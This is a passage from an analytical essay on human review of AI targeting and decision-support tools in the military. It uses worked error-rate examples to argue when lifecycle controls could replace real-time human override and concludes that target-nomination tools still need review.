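Air defence also differs because the enemy decides how many missiles arrive, and a missile hits the ship if nobody acts. The brigade decides how many images its software searches and how many flags it shows, and if flags outnumber reviewers, the unchecked ones can wait in a queue. Broken links are less of a problem for the brigade too, because a flag that cannot reach the analyst usually cannot reach the targeting cell either.

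Some targets do require speed. A rocket launcher may fire and drive away within five minutes, so waiting for a full review could let it fire again from somewhere else. A second source can save time. If radar has traced a rocket back to the same field, the analyst may be able to confirm the flag without studying the image for longer. The commander can also have staff check likely launch sites for civilians beforehand. The speed argument therefore applies to part of targeting, but no public evidence shows how large that part is.

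Complexity is a better argument for applying the air-defence reasoning to decision support, because no officer can follow every step of an agentic planner that has read thousands of documents. But testers cannot yet support broad claims about such planners, so complexity weakens prior control as well as review.

### Wrong flags with and without review

In the area discussed earlier, the tool wrongly flags 198 of 9,900 non-military vehicles, or 2 per cent. Analysts rejected 90 per cent of these flags in the trial, but 70 per cent may be a safer assumption for tired people in a war. At that rate, about 59 wrong flags would get through. If better testing exposed the tool's weaknesses, and the supplier retrained it until it wrongly flagged only 0.5 per cent, there would be about 50 wrong flags in total. The army could then abolish review and still let slightly fewer through than before.

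The advantage disappears if conditions change. In the bottom row of the table, an early snowfall has raised the error rate to 5 per cent.

| Share of non-military vehicles wrongly flagged | Wrong flags without review | Wrong flags left if review catches 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 50 | 15 |
| 2 per cent | 198 | 59 |
| 5 per cent | 495 | 149 |

The better choice depends on *p*, the share of days on which snow pushes either version of the tool to 5 per cent. The improved tool without review lets through an average of 49.5(1 − *p*) + 495*p* wrong flags a day. The original tool with review lets through 59.4(1 − *p*) + 148.5*p*. The two averages are equal when *p* is 1/36, and the original tool with review is safer if bad days are more common than that. An army cannot know before a war how common they will be.

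These figures overstate how well the analysts would do, because they assume that people still catch 70 per cent of wrong flags when the tool gets worse. At the 5 per cent rate, the tool raises 495 wrong flags and 95 right ones. The brigade only has enough staff to check the usual 293 flags at three minutes each. Analysts who tried to check all 590 would have about 90 seconds for each. If they kept to three minutes, they would leave 297 unchecked. Letting the unchecked flags through would send about 323 wrong flags to the targeting cell in total. Holding them back would reduce that to about 74, but would also leave about 48 genuine military vehicles in the queue. The rule for unchecked flags, which the army can write months earlier, matters more here than the skill of the analysts.

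The new errors may also be harder to spot. Suppose all 297 extra wrong flags occur because snow makes civilian lorries look like armoured vehicles. The analyst sees the same white shape that misled the tool, so she catches only 20 per cent of these errors, though she still catches 70 per cent of the other 198. Even with enough staff to check every flag, about 297 wrong flags would get through, twice the simple estimate of 149. A second analyst looking at the same picture would probably make the same mistake, but a thermal image might not mislead either of them.

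With this weaker review, the break-even point moves from one bad day in 36 to one in 21. So review is worth less than the table suggests, but it still protects the army against conditions nobody tested. The 20 per cent is a guess, and an analyst who caught none of the snow errors would add little on the days when the tool was worst.

Most of the monitoring described earlier would react too late to replace her. If confirmation takes ten days and the brigade searches a similar area each day, the improved tool could pass about 4,950 wrong flags before the first results from the snow arrived. A monitor that recognised snow could stop the flagging within seconds, but only if someone had anticipated snow. Using both the improved tool and the review is the safest arrangement in every row of the table.

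### When replacement is defensible

The UK Ministry of Defence declines to list which kinds of system are acceptable, because success can depend on choices at any point in the lifecycle. It does accept that some concepts might be impossible to deliver safely. It makes sense, then, to judge replacement by the circumstances of use. Before giving up real-time override, an army should be able to show all of the following:

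- It has no workable form of review. More staff, a slower pace or a queue would fail, or would do more harm than the errors they prevented.
- Conditions will stay within the tested limits for the whole period of use, or software will reliably stop the system when they don't.
- The total harm has a tolerable ceiling. A rough estimate is the number of wrong outputs a day, multiplied by the days before someone notices and by the harm from each.
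- Someone with the necessary authority and understanding can make any legal judgement in advance, and nothing likely to happen in the meantime would change it.
- A named person accepts responsibility for the arrangement and can end it.

The last condition is a matter of appointing someone, so the table compares three systems on the other four.

| Condition | Logistics tool | Missile-defence aid | Target-nomination tool |
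|---|---|---|---|
| No workable review | Yes, for cheap routine orders | Yes, during a mass attack | Rarely |
| Stable conditions or a reliable stop | Mostly | For short periods over open sea | No, because enemies adapt |
| A tolerable ceiling on harm | Yes, with spending limits | Partly, with a small zone and a short period | No |
| Legal judgement possible in advance | Little to judge | For a narrow class of objects | Seldom |

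Suppose a logistics tool places 1,000 orders a day for ordinary spare parts, and 20 are wrong. Returning a wrong part costs £50, so the errors cost £1,000 a day. Spending three minutes checking every order would take 50 hours a day and cost £1,500 at £30 an hour, but would save only £700 if reviewers caught 70 per cent of the errors. Even if nobody noticed the problem for a month, the loss would be only about £30,000. The army can reasonably rely on spending limits and a weekly audit for these parts. It should still require a person to approve orders for blood, ammunition and anything else that a unit under fire could not wait to have reordered.

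A missile-defence aid recommends which approaching objects a ship should shoot down. Before an expected attack, the captain could authorise it to fire automatically at anything flying below 100 metres and faster than 200 metres a second, inside a small zone over open sea. Airliners cruise too high and land too slowly to meet both criteria, and helicopters are always too slow. A friendly jet flying low would meet both, so the captain has to keep friendly aircraft out of the zone. While the authorisation lasts, the system is an autonomous weapon rather than a decision aid. The captain should therefore limit the authorisation to minutes or hours, keep the power to switch the system off, and let the operator veto a shot whenever there is time. Under those limits, it is defensible for lifecycle controls to replace real-time override, although the Patriot shootdowns show how using an automatic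 setting can become a habit.

**A target-nomination tool.** The vehicle-flagging tool fails nearly every test for replacing real-time override with lifecycle controls. The brigade can usually hold a flag until someone has checked it, the enemy has a strong incentive to create untested conditions, and each wrong flag could lead to deaths that no later correction could undo. Whether an attack is lawful may also depend on who has just got into the vehicle. Better testing and narrower limits are still worthwhile because they leave the analyst fewer errors to find and more time to find them. The brigade could do without a check on every flag if it used the flags only to decide where to send its drones, because a wrong flag would then only waste a flight.
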